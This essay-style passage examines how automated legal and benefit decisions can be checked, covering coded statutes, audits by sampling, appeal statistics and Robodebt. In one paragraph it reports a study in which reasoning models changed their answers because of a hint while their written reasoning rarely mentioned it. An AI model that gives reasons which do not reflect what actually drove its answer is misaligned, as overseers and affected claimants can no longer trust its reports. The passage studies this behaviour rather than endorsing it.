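Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home keep some of the profit tax-free. They must have owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two years in total out of the five years before the sale. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) used this rule in *Catala* to introduce a programming language of the same name, which they designed with lawyers. Each paragraph of the statute appears directly above the code that implements it, so a lawyer and a programmer can compare the two. France's public finance administration has since coded parts of its tax law this way, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The table gives a simplified version of section 121.

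| Statute | Program |
|---|---|
| The seller owned the home for two years or more in total | Met if the periods of ownership total at least 730 days |
| The seller used it as a principal residence for two years or more in total | Met if the periods of use total at least 730 days |
| The tax-free profit may not exceed $250,000 | The cap equals $250,000 |
| The limit is $500,000 for certain married couples | Exception: the cap equals $500,000 if the couple meets the conditions |

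Statutes usually state a general rule and then give exceptions, sometimes several paragraphs later. In most programming languages, the programmer is expected to put the special cases first. The programming language Catala keeps the order of the statute. The program looks for an exception that applies and uses the general rule if there is none. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, because either the programmer has made a mistake or the statute contradicts itself.

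Merigoux and colleagues also proved that the core step in translating Catala into an ordinary programming language preserves the meaning of the code. They used a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so the result covers all programs, not only those that were tested. But the proof starts from the Catala code, so it cannot show that the code matches the statute, which is written in English.

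To check that code matches the law, people have to read both. Eighteen French law students with no programming experience looked at part of the section 121 code after a two-hour course. Seven of them were ready to certify that it matched the law, but only two of those seven spotted a mistake the researchers had planted, a reversed "less than or equal" sign. Merigoux and colleagues found this very encouraging, given the short training and the unfamiliar country's tax law, but it gives less reason to trust a lawyer's certificate.

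Another option is to compare two programs' results. The same researchers coded France's family benefits, which are governed by 27 articles of law, and ran test households through both their program and the official online simulator. The results agreed, but when the researchers read the simulator's source code, they found an error that their test cases had not revealed. The simulator applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories, whom the law exempts.

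### Where the programmer has to choose

The program tests for 730 days where the statute requires "2 years". The regulation, in eCFR's *Exclusion of gain from sale or exchange of a principal residence*, accepts either 730 days or 24 full months. Suppose Ruth lives in her house from February through August three years in a row and from February through April in the fourth, then sells it. Between stays, she rents a room near a seasonal job. Her stays add up to 24 full months but only 726 days, because they include four Februaries. She meets the regulation's time requirement, but the program would deny her the exclusion.

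One more line of code would fix this, but Ruth's absences raise a harder question. The regulation counts short temporary absences as use, and its examples include a two-month summer holiday but exclude a one-year sabbatical. Ruth's five-month absences fall between the two. Whether the house was her principal residence at all depends on "all the facts and circumstances", including where she works and banks. The program takes the periods of use as an input, so someone has to judge these questions before it runs.

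Programmers can also make a choice without knowing it. A surviving spouse may use the $500,000 limit if the sale takes place no later than two years after the death. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, point out that two years after 29 February 2004 is 28 February 2006 in Java's standard date library, but 1 March 2006 in another common tool. For a widow who sold her home on 1 March 2006, the choice of tool could change the limit by $250,000.

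Researchers wrote software that searches a program for date calculations whose result depends on whether dates are rounded up or down, and gives examples of dates for which this happens. It found several such calculations in a Catala version of France's housing benefits. The researchers had to choose a rounding direction themselves while they tried to reach the agencies responsible. They thought it would be better to calculate the result both ways and use the one that favours the claimant. Catala now stops at an ambiguous date unless a programmer has specified a rounding rule.

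A program that stops in this way does part of what a good official does, because it detects that the rule has not settled the case. It can detect this only because the researchers knew what kind of gap to look for. The program that refused Dana's allowance would not have stopped, because the people who wrote it saw only one meaning in the word "earn".

Choices like that one can affect many people. French housing benefits go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year, according to a talk by Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022), in *Règles, calcul et politique*. The related article, *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits*, describes how researchers without access to the official source code rebuilt the calculation from the law and met the ministry staff who write the rules. The researchers found that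 developers translating the law had made small, unnoticed choices that were imprecise, simplified the law, or made something in it invisible. They also found that nobody in the administration had an overview of this area of law.

### Nine versions of the same law

Coding a statute by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to code about 15 per cent of section 121. Language models are much faster, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4.1 wrote Catala code for French tax law with valid syntax 88.8 per cent of the time. Valid syntax means the computer can read the code, but the code may still misstate the law. Amendments are a further problem. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites research in which models updated German statutes to include amendments and got only half of the single steps exactly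 right.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, examined the outcomes that such versions of the law would produce. They asked nine models to turn each of ten EU provisions into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. Another model call matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A solver, a program that can search all combinations of answers, then found every combination for which two trees gave different results. A model turned selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer could assess. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half gave different results in at least one case.

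Some of the disagreements reflected real legal questions. Eight versions of the EU's AI Act split four against four on whether it bans a system that sorts people by race for the police, and the European Commission and civil society groups also read the relevant exception differently. Other disagreements were mistakes. In a case about a gym contract, one version required two conditions where the law requires only one of them. Comparing two versions cannot reveal a mistake they share, and in the same case two versions misread the provision in the same way. The models had only the text of each provision, without guidelines or related articles, so versions written by lawyers might disagree less.

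### Proof that an agency followed its own rule

Even a well-written program doesn't protect people if the agency runs a different one. Publishing the program would let people check for this, but an agency may have reason to keep it secret, for example if the program selects tax returns for inspection. Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), proposed a way for an agency to prove that it applied one fixed rule to everyone without revealing the rule.

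The method relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The agency puts its program and a long random number through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string before deciding any cases. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the program, and the agency cannot later find a different program that fits it. If a court orders the agency to hand over the program and the random number, anyone can then recompute the string and check that it matches the published one.

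The method also needs zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that her two balls are different colours. Ben puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

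An agency could combine the two like this:

1. It publishes a commitment to its program.
2. For each case, it publishes commitments to the data it used and to the result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that this program, run on this data, gives this result.
4. The person affected opens the commitments to their own data and result, and uses a separate program to check the proof.

Dana could then be sure that no official had applied a special rule to her. If the agency also disclosed the rule, she could confirm that the €200 limit, as coded, produced her refusal. The tenant had no such assurance from the judge who disliked his accent and wrote a ruling about late notice. For a program of coded rules, proof of procedure can guarantee that the stated reason actually produced the decision.

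A proof of procedure cannot make the reason a good one, or the data true. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its visa lottery because a programming error had drawn about 90 per cent of the winners from the first two days of applications. The department could have published a valid proof of procedure for that draw, since it really had run the faulty program. To expose the fault, somebody would have had to specify that every entrant should have an equal chance, and ask for a proof of that as well. That requirement is easy to express in mathematics, unlike sensible treatment of late wages.

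### Do a model's reasons explain its answer?

The same proof would establish much less about a language model. It could show that a particular version of the model wrote Dana's refusal letter from her file. But the model is a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no line in it corresponds to the €200 limit, so the reasons in the letter need checking separately.

The sources are the easiest part to check. Quotation checks like those in the Los Angeles assistant can confirm that they are real, but a real source may not support the statement attached to it. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that look up documents before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) reports that the tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support their answer, for between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions. Models have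 improved since then, but the Los Angeles assistant still made some wrong recommendations even though all its quotations were real.

A model can also give a correct, well-sourced answer for reasons that have little to do with the ones it states. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. In a benefits case, the unmentioned hint might be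 a claimant's surname or a note from a junior official.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) tests reasoning on legal texts. Models translated pairs of statements into formal logic. A solver then determined, strictly from the formulas, whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or was left open, and a language model attempted the same task. They often disagreed, mostly over whether the second statement followed or was left open, and the solver was much more likely to find the information insufficient. Some of the model's extra conclusions may be right, because any reader supplies background facts that the formulas omit. But in those cases the formulas are not the full basis for the answer, even if the model presents them as its reasoning. A tendency to find an answer where the text leaves the matter open is also a flaw in a system meant to pass hard cases to a person.

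An agency can test the reasons given for a model's decision without looking inside the model, by changing the facts of the case. If Dana's letter gives her weekly income of €600 as the reason for refusing her claim, changing that figure to €150 should reverse the refusal, and changing her surname should not. Reasons that pass many such tests are a good guide to how the model will decide, which a claimant needs to know to challenge its decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would still object that reliably matching a reason is not the same as deciding for that reason.

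### What a clean sample proves

Auditors can ignore a system's inner workings. Suppose they draw 300 of an agency's 200,000 decisions at random, carefully decide each case again, and find no mistakes.

Let p be the true share of wrong decisions. A randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors want the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce a clean sample. By convention, they take the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

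(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, 3/n is 1 per cent, or 2,000 wrong decisions out of 200,000. The true number may be zero, but the audit shows only that it is no higher than 2,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The table shows how much a larger sample would lower that limit, and how long the audit would take at the 14.1 minutes per case that the auditors in Los Angeles needed.

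| Cases checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decisions out of 200,000 | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 | 24 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 71 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 705 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 7,050 |

The rule assumes that auditors never miss an error. If they catch only eight in every 11, as the unaided students in Los Angeles did with the most serious defects, the error rate could be as high as about 1.4 per cent, or 2,750 wrong decisions, even if the auditors find no errors in 300 cases.

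Rare faults are also easy to miss. If late wages cause errors in one decision in 1,000, they affect 200 people, but a sample of 300 decisions has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. An overall figure can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If one claimant in 20 has irregular pay, the sample will include about 15 of them, and finding no errors in 15 cases is compatible with an error rate of 18 per cent for that group. An agency that suspects a problem should sample extra cases from the people the problem is likely to affect.

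Software has one advantage over human officials in an audit. A coded rule repeats its mistakes, so a single error in the sample can lead programmers to every other case like it. But a new version may behave differently, and a clean sample from the old version would then no longer describe the system in use.

### Quality checks in American benefit agencies

The best evidence on whether sampling improves decisions comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes about veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, its staff attorneys reviewed a small random sample of draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. Daniel Ho and colleagues, in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. Review made no appreciable difference to how often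 veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board.

Ho and colleagues think the programme's design probably caused this. The sample was random and large enough, but the reviewers had a reason to find few errors. Their reviews also produced the board's official accuracy figure, so every error they recorded made the board look worse.

The Social Security Administration, by contrast, used its data to find and address the causes of errors. Glaze and colleagues describe how its appeals staff recorded why cases came back from the Appeals Council and the federal courts, and mapped the reasons by office. The staff then ran focused reviews of how individual judges handled evidence and applied policy. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had probably developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result. The staff wrote training materials and made hundreds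 of changes to the procedural guidance. An audit should lead to this kind of work, but the evidence that it succeeded here is weaker than the evidence that the veterans' programme failed. The agency's internal studies link Insight, its tool for checking drafts, to better work, but there have been few formal evaluations of the tool's effect on accuracy.

Audits could soon carry more legal weight. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Each tool would have a file documenting its purpose, tests and versions, and a sufficiently important update would require a new procedure. One audit could then support many decisions, which is much less work than examining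 each one. But deference would also give agencies a stronger motive to report few errors, and the veterans' programme suggests the possible consequences. The proposal would be safer if agencies did not control their auditors and if courts asked how many errors a clean audit could have missed.

### What if there is no right answer to check against?

Critics can object that all these methods need a standard to check against, whereas judgement matters most where the rules do not provide one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about the judge who asked a chatbot what "landscaping" means. The judge was assuming that the question had one correct answer, and a better model would not make that assumption true. Linna and Linna's *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds that a judge has to decide even where the law has a gap. It finds that current techniques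 can help with narrow problems, but not with discretion or reasons that justify a choice.

The objection is right about individual cases at the edge of a rule. If lawyers disagree about whether Ruth's five months away count as a short absence, no audit can certify either answer as correct. Such disagreement also affects the figures agencies rely on. Glaze and colleagues note that the share of decisions that reviewers send back depends partly on who the reviewers are.

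It proves less about Dana's case. The software treated her case as settled, but most people who heard about the broken payroll system would probably agree that she should get the allowance. Experts can still agree on a case that needs judgement, and auditors can check whether they do by giving the same file to several experts who work separately.

Ho tried something similar with food safety inspectors near Seattle in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). Pairs of inspectors visited the same premises and recorded violations separately. They disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Nobody had a set of correct answers to compare their records with, but the health department learned which rules caused the disagreements and wrote guidance on them. The inspectors' results then seemed to vary less.

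An agency could include its software in such a panel. If ten experts agree and the software differs, that is strong evidence of an error. If the experts split five against five, the case needs a person who can give reasons for choosing a side. The average rate of agreement is less informative than these case-by-case comparisons. Suppose each expert independently takes the more common view 80 per cent of the time. Two experts will then disagree in 32 per cent of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), while software that always takes the common view will disagree with any one expert in only 20 per cent. The software will look more reliable than the experts, even though it rejects every claimant who depends on the less common view, including those for whom that view is the better one.

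A panel also has to see the right cases, and a random sample will seldom include the strange ones. The method used by Vernie and Grabmair could help find them. If one programmer had coded "earn" as pay for work done that week and another as money received that week, a solver comparing the two programs would have produced a case like Dana's before the launch, and the agency could have asked a panel about it. If both had coded it as money received, the solver would not have produced the case.

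## How many wrong decisions does a right of appeal correct?

Dana can find the fault in her case without a solver. She knows that her employer paid her late, and she has good reason to say so, because she will lose her allowance if nobody finds out. An appeal relies on people like her, who have information that the original decision-maker lacked and the most to gain by giving it to a reviewer.

British figures suggest that further evidence from claimants can change decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Personal Independence Payment (PIP) towards the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. Claimants who dispute a decision must first ask DWP to reconsider it. In 2019 staff began contacting some of them to ask for more evidence. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent that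 January to 39 per cent in December. This wasn't an experiment, so something else may have contributed.

### What an appeal needs

Dana's information will reach a reviewer and help her only if several things go right:

- The agency has to tell her that it has refused the allowance and that she can appeal.
- The letter has to give a reason she can understand. "Weekly income: €600" would show her the mistake, but "earnings condition not met" might not.
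- She needs time to get payslips from an employer whose payroll system has just broken down.
- She may need help to see that the dispute is about the word "earn".
- The reviewer has to be free to read the rule differently from the software.
- She needs money to live on until the reviewer decides.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) arrives at a similar list by asking what a system needs beyond accuracy for people to accept its authority. Abiri also wants published time limits, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result.

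American law has long recognised that delay can cause harm. New York City stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court ruled that the city had to hold one first, as the lecture slides *Contestability and Law* recount. Delay can do more damage in health care. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes an insurer that refused a CT scan to a patient with endometrial cancer. The patient's doctor won the appeal, and statistics count such a case as a corrected error even though the scan came five weeks late.

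### The arithmetic of appeal

Let N be the number of decisions and e the share that wrongly go against the person. Let a be the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and r the share of those appeals that succeed. Appeals then correct N·e·a·r decisions, and the number of errors left is

N·e·(1 − a·r)

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10 per cent of them, or 10,000, wrong. If 12 per cent of the people affected by these errors appeal, the tribunal hears 1,200 of the cases. If 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 960 errors and leaves 9,040. The table shows the results if one of these figures changes.

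| Change | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 9,040 |
| Every wrongly treated person who appeals wins | 1,200 | 8,800 |
| Twice as many of them appeal | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| An officer catches half the errors before the decisions go out | 5,480 | 4,520 |

A perfect tribunal would make little difference, because 88 per cent of the errors never reach it. The officer's check helps far more, since nobody has to request it.

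The last row assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that appeals work equally well on the errors the officer catches and the errors the officer misses. The officer may catch the obvious mistakes, such as a mistyped income, and these may also be the mistakes that people notice and win appeals over. In the extreme case, the officer has already caught all 960 errors that appeals would have corrected, so appeals add nothing and 5,000 errors remain. At the other extreme, the officer missed all 960, and appeals reduce the remaining errors to 4,040.

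A second check is therefore most useful when it differs from the first. A tribunal will tend to miss the same cases as the officer if it reads the same file and asks the same question, but listening to Dana gives it information the officer never had.

The formula also leaves out mistakes in people's favour. Few people appeal against a payment they should not have received, so an agency needs audits to find these mistakes.

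### Appeals against American health insurers

Some of the most detailed figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the US government's health cover for older and disabled people. Each insurer receives a fixed sum per patient, which gives it a reason to refuse expensive care. Doctors often need the insurer's approval before they treat a patient.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, shows that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. The insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the refusals under appeal. Appeals therefore reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9 per cent of the total, while more than 3.6 million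 went unchallenged.

The rates vary widely with the type of care. The table combines figures from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), which summarises two inspector general reports on care after a hospital stay. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed through appeal |
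|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Automation is also easiest to trace in nursing facilities. Half of these requests went through naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group. Ross and Herman, who investigated the company for the health news outlet STAT, describe an industry that predicts how much therapy patients will need and when they can go home. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* states that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide admissions and lengths of stay, though LeadingAge represents care providers, who lose income when insurers refuse requests.

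The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that naviHealth refused 14 per cent of requests in June 2024. Insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11 per cent, and other contractors 9 per cent. Insurers overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed, compared with 95 per cent of all appealed nursing facility refusals, so refusals from other sources were overturned nearly as often. The figures don't show which refusals naviHealth's algorithm caused.

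### How many errors did those appeals correct?

The inspector general's 2022 review can be used to answer this question because it started from a random sample of refusals instead of from appeals. Insurers' own statistics do not show which unchallenged refusals were wrong. For the review, coding experts and doctors examined the files for refusals issued by 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019. They estimated that 13 per cent of that week's 12,273 treatment refusals, or about 1,600, were for care that met Medicare's rules.

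Within three months, insurers had reversed refusals of this kind amounting to 3 per cent of the total, mostly because someone appealed. They therefore corrected roughly a quarter of their errors (3 out of 13). Every wrong refusal in the sample that was appealed was reversed, so r in the formula was 100 per cent, and the remaining errors went uncorrected almost entirely because a was low.

The sample was small, and the reviewers found some cases hard to classify because the insurers had applied extra medical criteria whose legality was unclear. But the result is a nearly direct measurement of what a right of appeal achieves, and such measurements are rare.

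Errors are corrected slightly more often when insurers refuse to pay for treatment that has already taken place. The HHS Office of Inspector General judged 18 per cent of these refusals wrong, and insurers reversed a third of the wrong ones within three months. Most of the errors stood for at least that long, even though the hospitals and doctors left unpaid can have staff to chase the bills.

### British disability benefits

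PIP is a useful comparison because people make most of the decisions. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, noted some years ago that DWP did not take benefit decisions by software alone. The department does automatically refuse claimants who miss the deadline for returning a form, but the figures below exclude these refusals because they cover only decisions made after an assessment.

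DWP made 3.6 million such initial decisions between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants asked it to reconsider 710,000 of them, and it changed the award in 16 per cent of the reconsiderations it completed. About a third of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. DWP conceded 19 per cent of appeals before the hearing. Tribunals overturned 65 per cent of the decisions that reached a hearing. Of all the initial decisions, claimants appealed against 7 per cent and tribunals overturned 3 per cent.

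Neither the 65 per cent nor the 3 per cent is an error rate, though campaigners can quote the first as evidence that the department is usually wrong, and ministers can quote the second as evidence that it is nearly always right.

### Why a high overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that change the original decision. It can differ from the error rate across all decisions because people who appeal are not typical. In the earlier example, an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people out of 100,000, of whom 1,200 appeal and 960 win. If the other 90,000 were correctly refused and 270 of them appeal and lose, the overturn rate is 65 per cent (960 out of 1,470). If 2,700 of them appeal and lose, it is 25 per cent (960 out of 3,900). The agency's error rate is 10 per cent in both cases.

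American insurers, for example, overturned more than 80 per cent of appealed refusals in 2019, according to KFF. The inspector general judged 13 per cent of the refusals in a sample from that year to be wrong.

Some reversals also have little to do with an earlier mistake. A doctor may leave out a document the first time and send it with the appeal, in which case the refusal was right on the evidence available. An insurer may also reverse a refusal for tactical reasons. If it upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the insurer's public quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to grant the ones they get. An insurer that does this still saves money on the refusals that nobody appeals.

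The reviewers' standards also affect how many appeals succeed. In 2022 only 28.7 per cent of appeals succeeded in traditional Medicare, which the government runs and which requires approval for far fewer services. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, overturn rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14 to 86 per cent, according to the American Hospital Association. The insurers' first decisions probably did not differ that much in quality.

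A high overturn rate is still a good reason to investigate. If insurers reverse their refusals in 95 per cent of nursing facility appeals, some of the 82 per cent of refusals that nobody challenged were probably wrong too. Someone would have to review a sample of those unchallenged refusals to find out how many.

### Who doesn't appeal?

Official statistics do not record why people do not appeal, but the procedures suggest some reasons. In the PIP figures, at least half of completed reconsiderations ended with no change to the award and, so far, no appeal. Some of these claimants will have accepted the decision. Others may have been too ill or discouraged to go through a second dispute, especially as PIP is for people with serious health problems.

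Fees and delays stop some appeals. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows that 17 per cent of the immigration and asylum appeals closed between April and June 2026 ended because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. A refusal of care after a hospital stay delayed that care by five to six days on average, and a patient who cannot wait may pay privately or go home without it instead of appealing. Nursing home residents are often among the people least able to fight a refusal, yet insurers refused 40 per cent of their requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else.

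The average appeal rate does not show such differences. If a fifth of wrongly refused people have a capable relative or adviser and 40 per cent of them appeal, while only 5 per cent of the others do, the average is 12 per cent, as in the worked example. Two thirds of these appeals then come from the fifth who had help.

### Would AI help for claimants change this?

A chatbot can explain a refusal letter, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal in minutes. Caputo argues more generally that AI could make it much cheaper for the public and courts to examine official records. If so, more wrongly refused people might appeal. Dana would still have to mention the late wages, but a good chatbot would prompt her to.

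Levesque (2024) worries that most people would get cheap automated approximations of legal advice while the well-off would keep human lawyers and human review, an advantage Levesque calls "analog privilege". This is a fair objection to replacing advisers with chatbots, but it applies less to people like Dana, who may otherwise have nobody to ask.

The bigger difficulty is the tribunal's capacity. Suppose it receives 3,900 appeals a year, the most it can hear, with 1,200 from wrongly refused people and 2,700 from correctly refused people. If AI help triples both groups, the tribunal receives 11,700 appeals but still hears only 3,900. It corrects 960 errors, as before, and adds 7,800 cases to its queue. If it hurries to hear more cases, it will decide more of them badly.

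The result is better if the assistant tells people when they have a weak case. Suppose appeals from wrongly refused people triple while appeals from rightly refused people stay at 2,700. The tribunal then corrects almost 1,800 errors without hearing any more cases, because more of the appeals it hears come from people who were wrongly refused.

British benefit tribunals already receive more appeals than they close. Between April and June 2026 they received 46,000, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, and closed 31,000. The queue reached 129,000 cases, about a year's work at that rate. The rise has two simpler explanations than chatbots, though chatbots may also have contributed. In the quarter to April, DWP completed 42 per cent more reconsiderations than a year earlier, and each one opens the way to an appeal. The share of new PIP claims that led to an award had also fallen, from 43 to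 37 per cent, so more people had a refusal to appeal against.

### A right to contest the rule

In *The Right to Contest AI*, legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge decisions by AI, including those made by private companies. They observe that American proposals mostly try to reduce risks across a whole system, through audits and impact assessments, and they want an individual right as well. EU data protection law already contains one for certain automated decisions, but they note that regulators had given little guidance on what it requires.

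They classify such rights by whether the law sets precise terms in advance or leaves a general standard for someone to interpret later, and by whether it focuses on the procedure or specifies when the challenger should win. Dana's allowance illustrates the four combinations.

| | Precise terms | General standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A new officer must answer within 30 days | The agency must give her a fair chance to respond |
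| Result | The agency must pay if payslips show that her wages covered several weeks | The agency must pay if the refusal was unreasonable |

Precise terms take less work to apply to thousands of cases, and Dana can tell whether the agency has met them. But a precise rule about late wages exists only if someone foresaw late wages. The general standard in the bottom right-hand corner helps with unforeseen cases, and applying it takes a reviewer with judgement.

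An individual right of appeal is also limited because many people may share Dana's problem. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that people may want to challenge a system's data or purpose, not only its answer in their own case. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes rights for groups to contest AI systems together.

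When a coded rule is wrong, one successful appeal can correct every decision it affected, provided the agency then fixes the code and reopens the other cases. Suppose 20 people have lost their allowance because of how the word "earn" was coded, and each has a 9.6 per cent chance of appealing and winning, as in the worked example. If the agency corrects only the decisions that are successfully appealed, about two people get their money. But the chance that at least one of the 20 wins, which could lead to all 20 errors being corrected, is 87 per cent (1 − 0.904²⁰). With 200 people, at least one success is almost certain. These figures assume that the appeals succeed or fail independently. They may not, because a tribunal that accepts the coded meaning of "earn" would reject them all.

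Insurers sometimes learn from a dispute. One refused to pay for radiotherapy because its software misread the dates the insurer had already authorised. The provider sent a screenshot as proof, and the insurer paid and updated the system. Another insurer found a software fault only when the inspector general asked for a file, and reported that the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

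An agency can also correct a single case without changing the rule behind it. JUSTICE found no apparent process at DWP for working out why tribunals kept overturning its decisions and then changing its practice. If an agency concedes before a hearing, the claimant gets the money sooner, but no tribunal rules on the point. Even a ruling against the agency may change little, as happened with Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme.

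### Can another machine hear the appeal?

A machine could decide appeals almost immediately, which would remove the queue. An agency could also have a second program check every refusal without waiting for anyone to appeal, though this would be verification rather than appeal.

Suppose the second program flags 30 per cent of the 10,000 wrong refusals. It would find 3,000 errors, three times as many as the human tribunal corrected. But if it also flags 5 per cent of the 90,000 correct refusals, it would raise 4,500 false alarms. If the agency let the program reverse refusals without human review, it would make more new errors than it corrected, which would be acceptable only if a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong payment. Sending the 7,500 flagged files to officers would be safer, and they would be reviewing cases where a mistake is four times as likely as among refusals overall.

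The second program must also differ from the first, or it may repeat the same mistake and make it look confirmed. A useful one would detect that Dana's €600 is four times her usual wage and ask her, before the refusal goes out, whether it was for one week's work. It would also put such questions to people who would never have appealed.

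## Why did the safeguards fail in the large benefit scandals?

In the 2010s, benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of taking too much money. All of them had a right to appeal, and other officials were responsible for checking the agencies' work. Software made most of the decisions in Australia and Michigan. In the Netherlands, it helped choose whom to investigate, but officials made the decisions and judges upheld them.

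### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the earnings people had reported with the yearly figures that employers send to the tax office. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a campaign group's collection of passages from the official inquiry, reports that people had to go online and explain any difference between the two. If they didn't respond or couldn't explain it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the average as the person's real earnings.

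Suppose Liam earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses his job. From January to June he earns nothing and correctly receives an allowance of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the allowance falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. His employer reports the A$26,000 as earned over the whole year, so the software divides it by 26 fortnights. The table shows the result for each fortnight from January to June.

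| | Real earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in the allowance | A$0 | A$450 |
| Allowance due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Allowance paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt comes to A$5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty raises it to A$6,435. Liam owes nothing.

The yearly total is correct, but the law requires the amount he earned in each fortnight, and an average gives that only if his earnings were steady. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the inquiry on this point, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Dana's software made the opposite mistake when it counted four weeks' wages as one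 week's.

Before Robodebt, officials used averages only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. They also examined the file and asked employers for details before deciding that a debt existed. Robodebt left that work to recipients, who might have to find payslips from five years earlier. The department went from raising about 20,000 debts a year by hand to raising 20,000 a week. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Carney, a legal scholar, had ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member.

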